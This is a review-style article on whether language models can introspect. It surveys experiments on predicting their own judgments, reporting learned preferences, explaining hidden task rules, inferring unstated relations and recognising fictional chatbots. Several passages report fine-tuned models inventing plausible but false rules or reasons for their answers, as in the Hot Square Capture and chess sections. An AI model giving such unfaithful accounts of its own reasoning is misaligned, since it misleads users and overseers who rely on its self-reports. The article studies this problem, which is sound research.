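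Models have some ability to predict the judgments they would reach after reasoning, even without writing that reasoning out. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to forecast immediately which side of an ethical dilemma it would take after thinking it through. The forecasts were closer to its considered verdicts than its snap answers were. If the model had only been reporting its snap answers, the forecasts would have been no closer. But the forecasting question may also have helped by changing how the model read the dilemma. Naphade and colleagues found that a Qwen3 model spread its attention more widely over the text when asked for a forecast.

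In another of their experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions with randomly assigned words, and could then predict the first or second word of its answer without being trained to predict. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the prediction question contained the original question and the researchers restricted the output to the 50 possible words. The model might have just answered the original question as it had been trained to.

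### Could it be matching a familiar character type?

Pretraining text shows many people taking risks and also describes them, often in their own words. Fine-tuning on gambles may push a model towards such a character, and the model would then call itself bold because bold characters do. Similarly, fine-tuning on insecure code may push a model towards the character of a careless or malicious programmer, whose code would be described as insecure. In both cases the self-report would be correct, but only because the character happened to match the model's behaviour.

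Two findings by Bozoukov and colleagues fit this explanation. First, a minimal adapter on one layer produced most of the effect. Such a small change is more likely to have strengthened something the model already had than to have built a new ability to examine itself. Second, the internal directions for risk-taking and insecure code had little in common. The researchers suggest that the models may be adopting "self-aware personas" for particular situations rather than developing one general self-awareness. These results are also compatible with a general reporting ability that the model had before fine-tuning, if the two directions only supply it with different content.

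Results with random weights are much harder to explain this way, because no familiar type of buyer wants a small, bright flat near the station with a slightly higher monthly charge. A model could still partly succeed by relying on a loose type, such as someone who likes to live simply, and this might account for a correlation of 0.5. It is less likely to account for the 0.83 that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached.

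A more direct test would train a model on a mixture of preferences that fits no type, such as gambling with money but being very cautious about health, and then ask it about both. If the model describes itself by matching itself to a type, it should say it is bold or cautious in general, and so be wrong about either money or health.

### Evidence that a model reads its own internals

Even if both explanations failed, the model might still not be examining the process behind its choices. Fine-tuning could have separately created a policy and a stored statement such as "I give daylight a weight of 100", which would then be true without depending on the policy. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) describes this as a general weakness of experiments that train a model and then question it. The paper compares the model to a person who correctly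 guesses that they rely on a mental shortcut because they have read that most people do. The difference would matter in unfamiliar situations, since training can't supply a stored statement for each one.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that Plunkett's experiment has good controls against guessing from the prompt. They say it doesn't settle whether the models have an internal representation of their own processing, and Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that it does. The models know more than someone who sees only one question, but an outsider who could watch them choose could also estimate the weights, as the researchers did.

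Morris and Plunkett argue that better evidence would come from changing the model's internal state in a way that couldn't also give it the right answer. Their main example is concept injection, from Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept to Anthropic's Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought, which they sometimes did. The pattern for "all caps", for example, contains no information about being injected.

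Singh and colleagues tested four open-weight models with a third kind of trial, in which they pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt, without editing its activations. The models often classified these trials as injections too, so they may detect that something is unusual without recognising what kind of change caused it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence that models have privileged access to their own states as mixed.

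The most direct evidence on preferences comes from Atkinson and colleagues, who looked inside the network for a shared cause of choices and reports. They took the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at step 1,000, when its reports were poor, and at step 3,000, when they were good. They trained small adapters on top of each version, each to choose for one new character. This gave 32 matched pairs of models that chose almost equally well but differed greatly in how accurately they reported. For each model, they estimated how much every part of the adapter contributed to its choices and, separately, to its reports.

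If a model keeps its policy and its self-description in different places, the two lists of contributions should have little in common. The average similarity between the lists was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 would mean identical patterns. The researchers then switched on only the adapter parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task came back. The accurate reporters needed one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts as the inaccurate ones to recover the same share.

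This is good evidence that accurate reporters use some of the same learned weights to choose and to report, which they would not do if their reports came from a purely separate stored statement. It is weaker evidence about any particular model, because the scores of the two groups overlapped. Some accurate reporters had low similarity, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these might be right for the wrong reason. When they compared 100 characters within the step-1,000 model, the correlation between similarity and report accuracy was only 0.2, with an error range that extended almost to zero.

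## A hidden subtraction step, a board game and chess

A model that can state a single habit, such as a taste for risk, or a single number, such as the weight it gives to daylight, may still be unable to describe a procedure with several steps, which most problems require. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, the early 2026 LessWrong post with the addition task that models could guess, tests this directly. Emil Ryd answered readers' questions about it. The researchers were interested because, if models could describe their own reasoning faithfully, people could ask a model about its preferences or its alignment and put more trust in the answer.

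The researchers fine-tuned two models with public weights, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on four tasks: sorting numbers, looking up colours in tables, playing a small board game and solving chess puzzles. The models learned to answer without writing out any steps. The researchers then asked the models to explain their answers and the rules.

### A task with a known step in the middle

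When a model does a task well but describes it badly, the description may be wrong, or the model may be using a method the experimenter never thought of. The researchers therefore wanted a task where they could be fairly sure which intermediate step the model had to compute. If the model left that step out of its explanation, they could count the omission as a failure to report.

In the lookup task, each prompt begins with two tables. One gives a number for each of several Greek letters, and the other gives a colour for each of several numbers. The entries here are invented.

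| Letter | Number | | Number | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 14 | | 5 | blue |
| β | 3 | | 6 | green |
| γ | 9 | | 11 | red |
| δ | 20 | | 17 | yellow |
| | | | 23 | white |

The model receives two letters, say γ and α, and has to reply with a colour. It must find 9 and 14 in the first table, subtract the smaller from the larger to get 5, and find 5 in the second table, which gives blue. In symbols, with T₁ and T₂ for the two tables and *s* and *t* for the letters:

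colour = T₂( |T₁(s) − T₁(t)| )

The instructions never mention subtraction. A model that added the numbers would get 23 and answer white.

A program generates both tables afresh for every example, so only the procedure stays the same and the model can't memorise that γ and α go with blue. The researchers also tested the models on tables unlike those in training, to check that they had learned the procedure rather than tricks for particular entries. In every problem, a person can verify three intermediate values, which are the two numbers and their difference. The prompt contains the numbers but not the instruction to subtract, which can only come from the weights, as with the functions behind the codenames.

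### The game, the puzzles and the control

The researchers invented the board game, Hot Square Capture, so no web page explains it. Each player has one piece on a 4×4 board. White starts in corner a1 and Black in the opposite corner, d4. A piece moves exactly one square up, down, left or right. A player wins by capturing the other piece but can capture only from a "hot" square, one whose column and row numbers add to an even number. Column a counts as 1, so a1 is hot (1 + 1 = 2) and a2 is not (1 + 2 = 3). The hot squares form a checkerboard pattern.

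Two pieces can occupy the board in 16 × 15 = 240 ways, and either player may be next to move, which makes 480 positions. The researchers computed the best moves for all of them and found that 412 (86%) are draws if both sides play well. Draws are common because exactly one of any two neighbouring squares is hot, so when the pieces stand side by side, only one player is in a position to capture. In 48 positions, that player is next to move and wins at once. In another 4, the player to move is stuck in a hot corner and must step into a capture, and in another 16, the player to move can set up this trap.

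The capture rule therefore decides the result in only about one position in seven. In the rest, several moves often keep the draw, and a model could learn to avoid the bad ones without learning anything like the rule. It could even memorise a good move for each of the 480 positions. High accuracy at this game is weaker evidence that a model has learned a rule than high accuracy on the tables.

The chess puzzles come from the open database of Lichess, a free chess website. The model receives each position as a line of text listing the pieces row by row, and gives only the first move of the solution. The researchers measured accuracy on the 100 easiest puzzles to keep the training short. The model already learned the rules of chess in pretraining, so it has to explain why a move is good.

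Sorting was the control. The model received four to eight different whole numbers between 1 and 100 and had to put them in increasing order. Pretraining text is full of sorted lists, and the researchers reasoned that if a model couldn't state even this rule, it was unlikely to state a harder one.

### Right answers with invented reasons

After a model gave an answer, the researchers asked it to justify the answer and, for the games, to say what its move had changed on the board. For every task except chess, they also asked it for the rules in a separate conversation. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which was given the true rules, graded both kinds of reply.

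Task accuracy rose during training on all four tasks, but the quality of the explanations didn't rise with it on chess or the board game, Hot Square Capture. The accuracy of the stated rules for the board game didn't rise either. The researchers conclude that models trained to answer immediately can't give a correct reason for their answers and make one up instead. They exempt only the sorting task, so the conclusion also covers the hidden subtraction.

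The made-up reasons could sound like rules. In one reply about Hot Square Capture, the model wrote that a valid move lands on an "empty piece" and that the square between the two pieces must be hot. Moves in this game cover one square, and no rule mentions a square in between. The model did mention hot squares, but someone who had never seen the game could invent a similar rule from its name. A user could not tell from the reply that the rule was made up.

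On chess, gpt-oss-20b gradually lost the ability to write readable explanations. Llama wrote partly readable ones with false content. It called the pieces "a1" or "c2", after their squares, instead of knight or queen, because the moves in its training data were written that way. The researchers suspect that Llama could still tell the pieces apart, since it needed to in order to find good moves.

Both models could explain the sorting, though not reliably. Their justifications scored well throughout, but the sorted list was already in the conversation by then, and the rule is easy to see from a list like 7, 12, 45, 100. The separate question about the rules is therefore a fairer test. Sometimes a model answered it by saying that the order was lexicographical, by string length and then alphabetically.

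The researchers cite this answer as an example of unreliability, but the rule sorts whole numbers from 1 to 100 correctly, because shorter strings of digits are smaller numbers, and among strings of equal length, alphabetical order is numerical order. It fails only on inputs that the task never used. For example, it puts −5 after 3, because "−5" has two characters. A grader comparing it with the intended rule might mark it wrong, even though it would predict every list in the experiment. Whether it describes what the model does would depend on how the model sorts negative numbers.

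### A rule the models could state before any training

In the addition variant of the lookup task, models stated the rule about as often before training as after. Without the test before training, readers could easily have concluded that models could report addition but not subtraction.

If training doesn't change how often a model guesses, a simple correction shows how little such a success may be worth. Let *g* be the prior-guess rate, *s* the rate of correct statements after training, and *k* the share of answers that come from something the model learned. The model is right either because it learned the rule or because it guessed:

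s = k + (1 − k)g, so k = (s − g)/(1 − g)

Suppose a model states the rule 50% of the time after training and stated it 40% of the time before. Then *k* is 0.1/0.6, or about 17%, a third of the raw score. If the two rates are equal, *k* is zero, but the model may still have learned something it could report, since it writes the same sentence whether it knows the rule or guesses it.

The researchers suspect that guessing also explains the sorting result, because increasing order is the most obvious rule for a list of numbers. If so, none of their tasks shows a clear success. A stronger check for the tables would be whether models trained on subtraction answer "subtract" more often than models trained on addition do. Such a difference would have to come from training rather than from a default guess.

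Even a prior-guess rate can miss part of the problem, because fine-tuning may change how easy a model's behaviour is to guess. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour on DiscrimEval, a set of hypothetical decisions about people, and their predictions improved. Predictions based only on the average behaviour of other models also improved, because the fine-tuning had made the model's decisions more typical. The gain in self-knowledge is therefore the first improvement minus the second. If a model's accuracy rose by 12 points and that of the average by 9, the gain would be 3 points.

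### Reasoning aloud, playing well and still not knowing the rules

A possible defence of the models is that they never had a chance to put their reasoning into words. The researchers therefore trained both models on Hot Square Capture again, this time by reinforcement learning. The model wrote whatever reasoning it liked and then put its move in a box. The training method, a form of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model try each problem several times and compares the attempts. In its simplest form, an attempt *i* with reward *rᵢ* gets a push proportional to

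rᵢ − r̄

where r̄ is the average reward of the group. If two attempts out of eight find a good move and earn 1 each, the average is 0.25, and training makes those two more likely with a weight of 0.75 and the other six less likely with a weight of 0.25. The push applies to the whole text of an attempt. A false sentence about the rules becomes more likely too if a good move happens to follow it.

The researchers expected the models to develop readable reasoning about the game. Both models learned to play well, but their reasoning was incoherent or illegible, and neither could state the rules or give the right reasons for its moves. Before training, both had said they didn't know the rules of Hot Square Capture. Afterwards, Llama gave incorrect rules, while gpt-oss-20b still said in its reasoning that it didn't know the rules, even as it chose good moves. The denial is less harmful than the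 incorrect rules because it doesn't mislead the user about how the game works.

One reader of the post found this unsurprising, since the model earns no extra reward for writing "I know the rules". The researchers had also left out a penalty, common in this kind of training, that keeps a model's writing close to what it was before. Nothing in the training favoured clear prose over gibberish, as long as the move was right.

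Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect on written reasoning. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compared successive versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model with published training stages, on sums with two, four and six digits. Dalton gave one version's written steps to another to finish. Steps from the version trained by reinforcement learning led to more correct answers than steps from earlier versions, whichever version read them. But long addition, unlike Hot Square Capture, has a standard written method that the model had seen many times. A model may learn to give a more useful explanation of a task it already knows how to explain, which is different from putting a newly learned rule into words.

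*The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports a comparable result for chess, in a model that reasons in internal "latent thoughts" instead of words. Reinforcement learning raised the model's share of legal moves from 48% to 61%. But when the researchers tampered with the latent thoughts, they found that the model's play didn't depend on the specific content of those thoughts, either before or after the training. They conclude that the gain was in the weights. If the same is true of Hot Square Capture, the skill was never in the written reasoning, and reading it more carefully wouldn't reveal the rule.

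### Did the models learn a rule at all?

The researchers' main worry is that the training was too narrow. They trained each model on one task in one setting, with ten phrasings of the prompt for every task except chess. They kept it narrow to test whether a model could describe what it does without general knowledge of the task. But the models often did notably worse on tests that differed only slightly from the training. For example, a model that had learned to sort lists had trouble inserting a new number into an already sorted list.

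A person who understands sorting can do this without practice. The model's trouble suggests that it learned something tied to one layout, such as a way of turning one kind of prompt into one kind of reply. The researchers point out that such narrow knowledge may be hard for the model to use when it answers a question in another format, and that the method may have no short description. If it has none, "put the numbers in increasing order" would describe the outputs but not anything the model could find in itself to report.

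The comparison with the arithmetic functions supports this objection. Models fine-tuned on those functions could use what they had learned outside the training format, running a function backwards without having practised it, and they could often state the rule. The sorting models failed on a much smaller change from their training. If models that can use a rule in new formats can also state it in words, an experimenter could test for the first ability before asking for the second. To find out, researchers could train models on more varied versions of the same tasks and see whether their explanations improve, but the study leaves that to future work.

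Another reader suggested distinguishing rules that the model adopts as a trait of the assistant it plays from rules that it follows only as a reflex. This is close to the idea that a model describes itself by matching a familiar character type. If the distinction holds, a model should be able to describe its own risk-taking but not the rule it follows in an odd game with tables.

### A general loss of the ability to explain

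Fine-tuning on short answers can also damage a model's ability to explain anything. The researchers tried to prevent this by mixing ordinary instruction-following examples into the training data, but it only partly worked. After long training on chess, the models tended to answer any chess question with a move. Without the mixed-in examples, they completely lost the ability to give a coherent explanation. The problem was milder in the parity experiment, where models replied 0 or 1 to questions that called for "True" or "False".

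The chess result is therefore the hardest of the four to interpret. A model that replies "e2e4" when asked for its reasons may have no access to them, or it may have lost the tendency to write sentences about chess. The researchers say they can't tell which explanation is right. Asking the same model how a knight moves, or why a well-known opening is sound, would help. If it could answer those questions before training but no longer can, its failure to explain its own move isn't evidence about self-knowledge.

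The objection has less force for Hot Square Capture and the tables. Llama wrote full sentences about the board game. They were just false.

### Which computation does the model use?

Calling an explanation wrong assumes the experimenter knows the right one. The researchers define correct reasoning as the reasoning they are sufficiently confident is happening inside the model, and they accept they could be mistaken. For the tables, they infer this reasoning from the design of the task, without looking inside the network.

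A model could answer correctly without subtracting. It could take the smaller number, 9, and check which number in the second table brings it to 14 when added. It would arrive at 5 and answer blue. If it then described the rule as finding what to add to the smaller number, the description would be accurate, but a grader looking for subtraction might not accept it. This doesn't justify the explanations that models simply invented, but it shows that even a task built around one known step can be solved another way.

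Dalton's experiments on addition show how hard it is to settle such a question by examining a model's internals. Adding 47 and 38 requires carrying a 1 from the units to the tens, a known intermediate step much like the difference in the lookup task. Dalton trained probes, simple classifiers that read a value off a model's internal activations, and they recovered the carries well, with similar accuracy before and after reinforcement learning.

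If the model uses the value that the probe detects, changing that value should change the answer in a predictable way. For example, removing the carry in 47 + 38 should give 75, with the same units digit. Dalton tried to flip the carry by adding the probe's direction to the activations, by swapping a learned part of the activations between two problems, and by replacing whole activations with those from another problem. None of these methods worked reliably. On 64 test pairs, the second method gave the predicted answer once in the earliest version of the model and eight times in the final one. The third method never gave the predicted answer in its main configuration.

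Dalton doesn't conclude that the model ignores the carry. The model may spread the information over many places, or the interventions may have targeted the wrong ones. But the result is a reason not to conclude that a model performs a step just because the step is visible in its activations, let alone because the task seems to require it.

As with the preference reports, a model's explanation may not depend on the computation that produced its answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that this makes even an omission hard to interpret. If a model leaves out the subtraction, its explanation may not have depended on that step, or it may have depended on the step without mentioning it. The transcript would look the same in both cases, so asking more questions can't distinguish them, and a researcher would have to trace the computation inside the network.

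### Would a larger model do better?

A reader objected that the study covered only two fairly small models without reasoning training, and strongly suspected that reasoning models would do much better, perhaps even when they had to answer immediately. Ryd agreed that testing more models would be good, but replied that gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model that OpenAI had released only six months earlier. The reader withdrew that part of the objection and found the results more surprising.

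The point about size still stands, but the evidence on it is mixed. Without an extra adapter, the models in *Introspection Adapters*, which ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, reported their learned behaviours less than 10% of the time, and the rate stayed flat as the models grew. But the preference experiments found accurate reports only in models of about 30 billion parameters, larger than either model here. A study of sizes up to 14 billion could miss such a change.

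Other kinds of self-knowledge improve more smoothly with size. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested whether models can detect concepts that researchers inject into their activations. All the models with more than a billion parameters beat chance, and larger ones generally did better. On one test of comparing injection strengths, scores for Google's Gemma 4 models rose from about 85% for the smallest to about 95% for the largest. Noticing a disturbance is much simpler than describing three steps in order, so these results are weak evidence about whether a larger model would mention the subtraction.

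For more recent models, the closest evidence comes from rules learned in the prompt. In the text games of *HERO'S JOURNEY*, stating the rules correlated more strongly with playing efficiently in games about object attributes (0.72) than across all the games. GPT-5.4-mini showed this pattern most clearly. But these models had the evidence in their prompts and could reason about it in words.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the four tasks on a larger model. A repeat would also need the untrained model's guesses for comparison, and these would probably improve with size, since a more capable model is better at working out what a researcher might do with two numbers and a table of colours. One reader proposed optimising a prompt until it conveys the rule, but as Ryd replied, that extracts a description without testing whether the model itself can give one.

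## Order, inclusion and other relations learned only in training

The models trained to sort lists may have learned only how to produce sorted lists, and not an ordering. We can test whether a model has learned a relation such as "smaller than" by checking whether it can infer that a is smaller than c, given that a is smaller than b and b is smaller than c. A model that can't make this inference has little to report except the pairs it memorised.

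Three studies from 2025 test whether models draw conclusions not stated in their training data. Only the study of fictional chatbots asks a model to state what it inferred. The study of order, equality and inclusion counts correct yes/no answers, and the study of linked facts about invented people measures how highly a model ranks the right answer.

### Ten new words for an old relation

Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained small models on statements about unknown items and then asked about pairs that the training had left out. They tested three properties:

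- Reflexivity: everything is equal to itself, so a = a.
- Symmetry: if a = b, then b = a.
- Transitivity: if a < b and b < c, then a < c.

"Smaller than" has the opposites of the first two properties. Nothing is smaller than itself, and if a is smaller than b, then b is not smaller than a. The same holds for "proper subset", the relation of dogs to animals.

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. Shaki and colleagues added new tokens to the model's vocabulary, gave each a random embedding, and, unusually, adjusted only those embeddings until the model correctly answered questions such as "Is ⟨a⟩ smaller than ⟨b⟩?" The order task used ten items. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, where an embedding has 4,096 numbers, training therefore changed 40,960 numbers and left about 8 billion unchanged.

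Here the weights that process the words "smaller than" stay frozen, so any grasp of the relation must come from pretraining. The new embeddings only determine how the ten items fit into it. Ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, could teach a model how the relation works or disturb what it already knew. The new tokens also have no associations from pretraining, whereas letters such as a and b already have an order.

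The method doesn't show when the inference happens, though. Training might place b beyond a, and c beyond b, in some direction that the model already uses for size. Training would then have determined the answer to "Is a smaller than c?" before the question was asked. The researchers conclude that the core reasoning happens during training, as Evans suggested for some inductive cases.

### A perfect score for agreeing

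An earlier preprint, *Out-of-Context Relational Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reports results by relation and by number of steps. In one version of the order task, the training data held only the nine neighbouring pairs of a chain, from e₁ < e₂ to e₉ < e₁₀, which together imply the order of every other pair. After training, Llama 3 8B classified the more distant pairs correctly 97–99% of the time, including e₁ and e₁₀, which are nine steps apart.

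The high transitivity score isn't evidence of reasoning, because all the test statements were true and the model had learned to accept every statement. Its training data contained only true statements. When asked about reversed pairs, such as e₂ < e₁, it was right 1% of the time, and when asked whether an item is smaller than itself, it was right 9% of the time. It wasn't merely answering "yes", because some questions were of the form "Is it wrong that…?", where accepting the statement means answering "no".

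The researchers therefore ran a second version that included examples of the properties they were not testing. For transitivity, they added false statements that an item was smaller than itself or than the one before it. Llama 3 8B averaged 65% across all the tests, compared with 49% for accepting statements as often as they were true in training. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored 62%, and Mistral 7B scored 60%.

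These are the scores of Llama 3 8B in the second version:

| Relation | Item compared with itself (%) | Reversed pair, nearest to farthest (%) | Chain, two steps to longest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than | 58 | 12 → 97 | 61 → 90 (nine steps) |
| Equal to | 98 | 62 → 72 | 57 → 45 (four steps) |
| Proper subset | 45 | 65 → 94 | 66 → 68 (four steps) |

The 12% result is the biggest problem for any self-report, because the model usually accepted e₂ < e₁ even though it had trained on e₁ < e₂. If it described the items as arranged from smallest to largest, the description would match the training data but not the model's answers about neighbouring items.

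### Why more steps made order easier

If a model answered by chaining pairs together, it should be less accurate on longer chains. With a 90% chance of getting each link right, it would get every link right 81% of the time in a two-step chain and only 39% of the time in a nine-step chain. For "smaller than", however, accuracy rose with the number of steps. Similarly, people compare 2 with 9 faster and more accurately than 2 with 3.

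Shaki and colleagues suggest that the models compare the items by a fuzzy routine in which noise matters less when the items are far apart. Suppose training puts the ten items on a line, one unit apart, with an error of standard deviation σ in each position. The chance of judging a pair *d* units apart correctly is then

Φ(d / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 5, this gives 61% at two steps and 90% at nine, the same as the model's scores. It gives 76% at five steps, where the model scored 65%, so the fit is rough. But the direction is right, and a model that chained pairs together would show the reverse.

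The results for equality were different. The items formed two groups, and the training data linked neighbours within each group. Accuracy fell as the chain of links between two items got longer, and it was above chance only for two-step chains. This also fits the idea of noisy positions. Equal items should have the same position, but if each link leaves a small gap, the gaps add up until items far apart in the chain look different.

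The learned embeddings offer some support. When the researchers reduced them to two dimensions, the items in the order task lay along a curve in the right sequence, much as Llama's embeddings for the numbers 0 to 99 do. The two groups of equal items formed two clusters. However, these patterns were clear only after the researchers averaged the embeddings from ten training runs, so they are weaker evidence about what any one trained model had learned.

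The published abstract adds that the right answer can be extracted by asking in several phrasings, although the models don't answer every query consistently. As a rough illustration, if a model is right 65% of the time and its errors on 25 phrasings are independent, the majority answer is right about 94% of the time. Real errors are not independent, since all the phrasings use the same embeddings, and a badly placed item would lead to wrong answers in all of them. Even so, a single reply is weak evidence of what such a model has learned.

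Shaki and colleagues also propose a new explanation for the reversal curse, that it comes from the ambiguity of "is". For example, "students are humans" doesn't imply that humans are students. Their evidence is that Llama 3 8B learned the symmetry of equality, which has no such ambiguity. This doesn't establish their explanation, because a yes/no question contains both items. The model never has to produce the missing one, as it does when asked which town Olga Petrie is mayor of. The earlier success with inverting functions was a stronger test, because the model had to supply the input itself. Mistral 7B also scored only 40–49% on the symmetry test for equality.

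On chains of "smaller than", the trained model did better than in-context learning, in which the unmodified model had the statements in its prompt and scored 37–39%, worse than guessing. This comparison is not quite fair either, because the prompts contained only the minimal set of statements, without the false ones that had helped in training. On the symmetry of equality, the unmodified Llama scored 81%, higher than the trained model.

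### Facts that occur together

The models in these experiments already knew the relations from pretraining. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when training data link two unrelated properties.

The researchers invented a list of people and split them into five groups. Everyone in a group shared two properties, such as living in Paris and speaking French. The fine-tuning data stated the first property for everyone but the second for only 20% of them. They then tested whether the model attributed the second property to the other 80%. If Raul lives in Paris and the data states that other Parisians speak French, the model should infer that Raul does too.

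One set linked cities to their real languages. Another linked the cities to the wrong languages, so that Paris might go with Japanese. The remaining sets linked countries to programming languages, professions to colours, and sports to music. The score is the average rank of the expected answer among all the facts and second properties, where 0 means the model ranked it as the most likely.

| Model | City and language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
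|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

The five facts and five second properties make ten candidates, so a random order would give an average rank of 4.5. A model that knew it should name a music genre, but not which one, would average 2. Scores for the real links are close to perfect. Of the 20 scores for invented links, 17 are below 2, so the models usually carried the invented link over to new people. Qwen2 mostly failed to do this for cities and programming languages. The researchers think the real links were easier because they agree with what the models had learned in pretraining.

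Four people per group with both properties could be enough for a model to link the two. Huang and colleagues call the result generalization when the link is causal and hallucination when it is not. The second label is a little harsh. In the training data, every person from one country whose programming language was given used Java, so someone who knew only that data might also bet on Java for the next person. The bet is an error only to someone who knows that countries don't determine programming languages, which the models presumably learned in pretraining. A rank also shows only which answer a model preferred, not how confident it was.

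### Why one layer is enough to make the link

To explain why a few examples suffice, Huang and colleagues studied a far simpler model, a transformer with a single attention layer. It receives a person *s* and a relation *r*, such as "speaks". With the attention held fixed, its score for an answer *a* is the sum of two entries in a table W:

score(a) = W(a, s) + W(a, r)

They compared storing the table as a single matrix, W, with storing it as the product of an output matrix and a value matrix, as real transformers do. Both versions can represent the same tables. When trained on 80 people, with the second property given for one person in four, both learned the training data perfectly, but only the product version predicted the second property correctly for the remaining people.

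The difference arises because gradient descent, the usual training procedure, ends up with different tables out of the many possible. Huang and colleagues prove that training the single matrix tends towards the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Training the product tends towards the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is low when the columns resemble each other.

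A two-person example makes this concrete. Anna's training data mention both Paris and French, while Raul's mention only Paris. Fix the entries that training determines at 1, and let *x* be the entry that training leaves open:

| | Anna | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | x |

The Frobenius norm is √(3 + x²), which is smallest at x = 0, so the single matrix learns nothing about Raul's language. For a two-by-two matrix, the nuclear norm is

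√(3 + x² + 2|x − 1|)

This is √5, or about 2.24, at x = 0, and reaches its minimum of 2 at x = 1, where Raul's column is identical to Anna's. The product version therefore assigns French to Raul without any evidence about his language.

If three people like Raul share the table with Anna, the same calculation puts *x* at 1/√3, or about 0.58. This agrees with the general result. With m₁ people per group whose second property appears in training and m₂ whose second property doesn't, the right answer beats every wrong one by at least

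min(√(m₁/m₂), 1)

on a scale where the trained answers win by at least 1. The 20:80 split in the experiment with large models would give 0.5. The bound is above zero as long as the training data give the second property for even one person per group. Nothing in it depends on whether the link is causal, and this is why the same mechanism produces a correct inference about French and a false one about Java.

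The proof covers a model with fixed attention. With trainable attention, Huang and colleagues prove only that the single-matrix version fails, and they leave models with many layers to future work. Applying the theory to Llama or Gemma is therefore an extrapolation, though the experimental results are consistent with it.

The one-layer model also gets from Raul to French without the intermediate step through Paris, by making Raul resemble Anna. In the multi-step questions about the hidden city, by contrast, a model seemed to need the country before it could name a dish. Larger networks can learn intermediate steps. Evans lists an experiment by Ye and colleagues (2025), who trained transformers from scratch on symbolic data and saw them memorise first, then generalise to familiar kinds of problems, and finally to less familiar ones.

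This makes a fluent statement of a relation harder to interpret. Suppose one of Huang's fine-tuned models is asked why it thinks Raul codes in Java, and it replies that people in his country use Java. The reply might be faithful in the sense that it predicts the model's other answers well, yet be false about the world. It could also be wrong about how the model reached its answer, if the model never used the country at all. A similar reply about French would sound just as good and would happen to be true. Huang and colleagues never asked for such statements, so it is unknown how often models would give them.

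### Recognising a chatbot from its description

The chatbot experiment does require explicit statements. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) studied abduction, or inferring the most plausible explanation for an observation. For example, a wet lawn suggests rain, unless the day is dry and there is a sprinkler nearby.

Imran's group reversed Berglund's test and asked whether a model could go from a chatbot's behaviour back to its name. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on written descriptions of three fictional chatbots. Pangolin speaks German, and Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and always picks the wrong one. Both came from Berglund's earlier work. The group added Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They described each chatbot in 300 questions and answers, and checked that none contained an example of its behaviour.

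In their first experiment, the model had learned the descriptions in training and was shown the behaviour in the prompt. The prompt was a conversation in which the model had apparently already given, say, several answers in German, followed by a version of "What is your name and how do you behave?" After one or more German answers, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time and used the next most common name, Axolotl, less than 1% of the time.

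The model also called itself Pangolin 49% of the time when it had seen no examples. Correcting for this baseline gives (0.84 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or about 69%, so the German answers still mattered a good deal.

The other two chatbots gave no such result. GPT-4o was less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing answers full of words that begin with vowels than before. GPT-4o mini didn't reliably infer any of the names. The models were better at describing the behaviour, which they could do from the examples in front of them, than at naming the chatbot. The researchers wondered whether Pangolin was easier because its name takes fewer tokens, but pointed out that this wouldn't explain why the models also described Pangolin's behaviour more often than the others'.

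### Acting more like Axolotl and saying so less

The second experiment also removed the behaviour from the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on answers in which the share of words beginning with a vowel rose from 30–40% in the first round to over 90% in the last. None of these answers appeared with the name Axolotl. One version of the model had already been trained on the chatbot descriptions, and a control version had not.

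From the fourth round on, the version that had read the descriptions used significantly more words beginning with a vowel than the control did. After four rounds, about half of its words began with a vowel, a share the control took seven rounds to reach. Knowing about Axolotl seems to have made Axolotl's behaviour easier to learn, as knowing about Pangolin did in Berglund's reward experiment. GPT-4o mini showed no such benefit.

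The share of answers in which GPT-4o called itself Axolotl rose until the second round and then mostly declined. By the sixth round it was lower than before any of this training, even though the model behaved more like Axolotl than ever. Its descriptions of its own behaviour followed the same pattern. Testing only at the end would therefore have missed that the model reported its habit more often after the second round, when the habit was weaker.

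Imran and colleagues can't tell whether the decline is evidence against abduction. The model may have forgotten the descriptions as it trained on new data, as often happens in long fine-tuning runs. The habit may also make the descriptions harder to give. A model that avoids consonants at the start of words can say "I am Axolotl", but it can hardly explain that its words begin with vowels, since "words", "begin" and "vowels" all start with consonants. This could account for some of the lost descriptions, though not for the lost names. A better test would use a habit that doesn't constrain the wording of the answer, such as always recommending the cheaper product.

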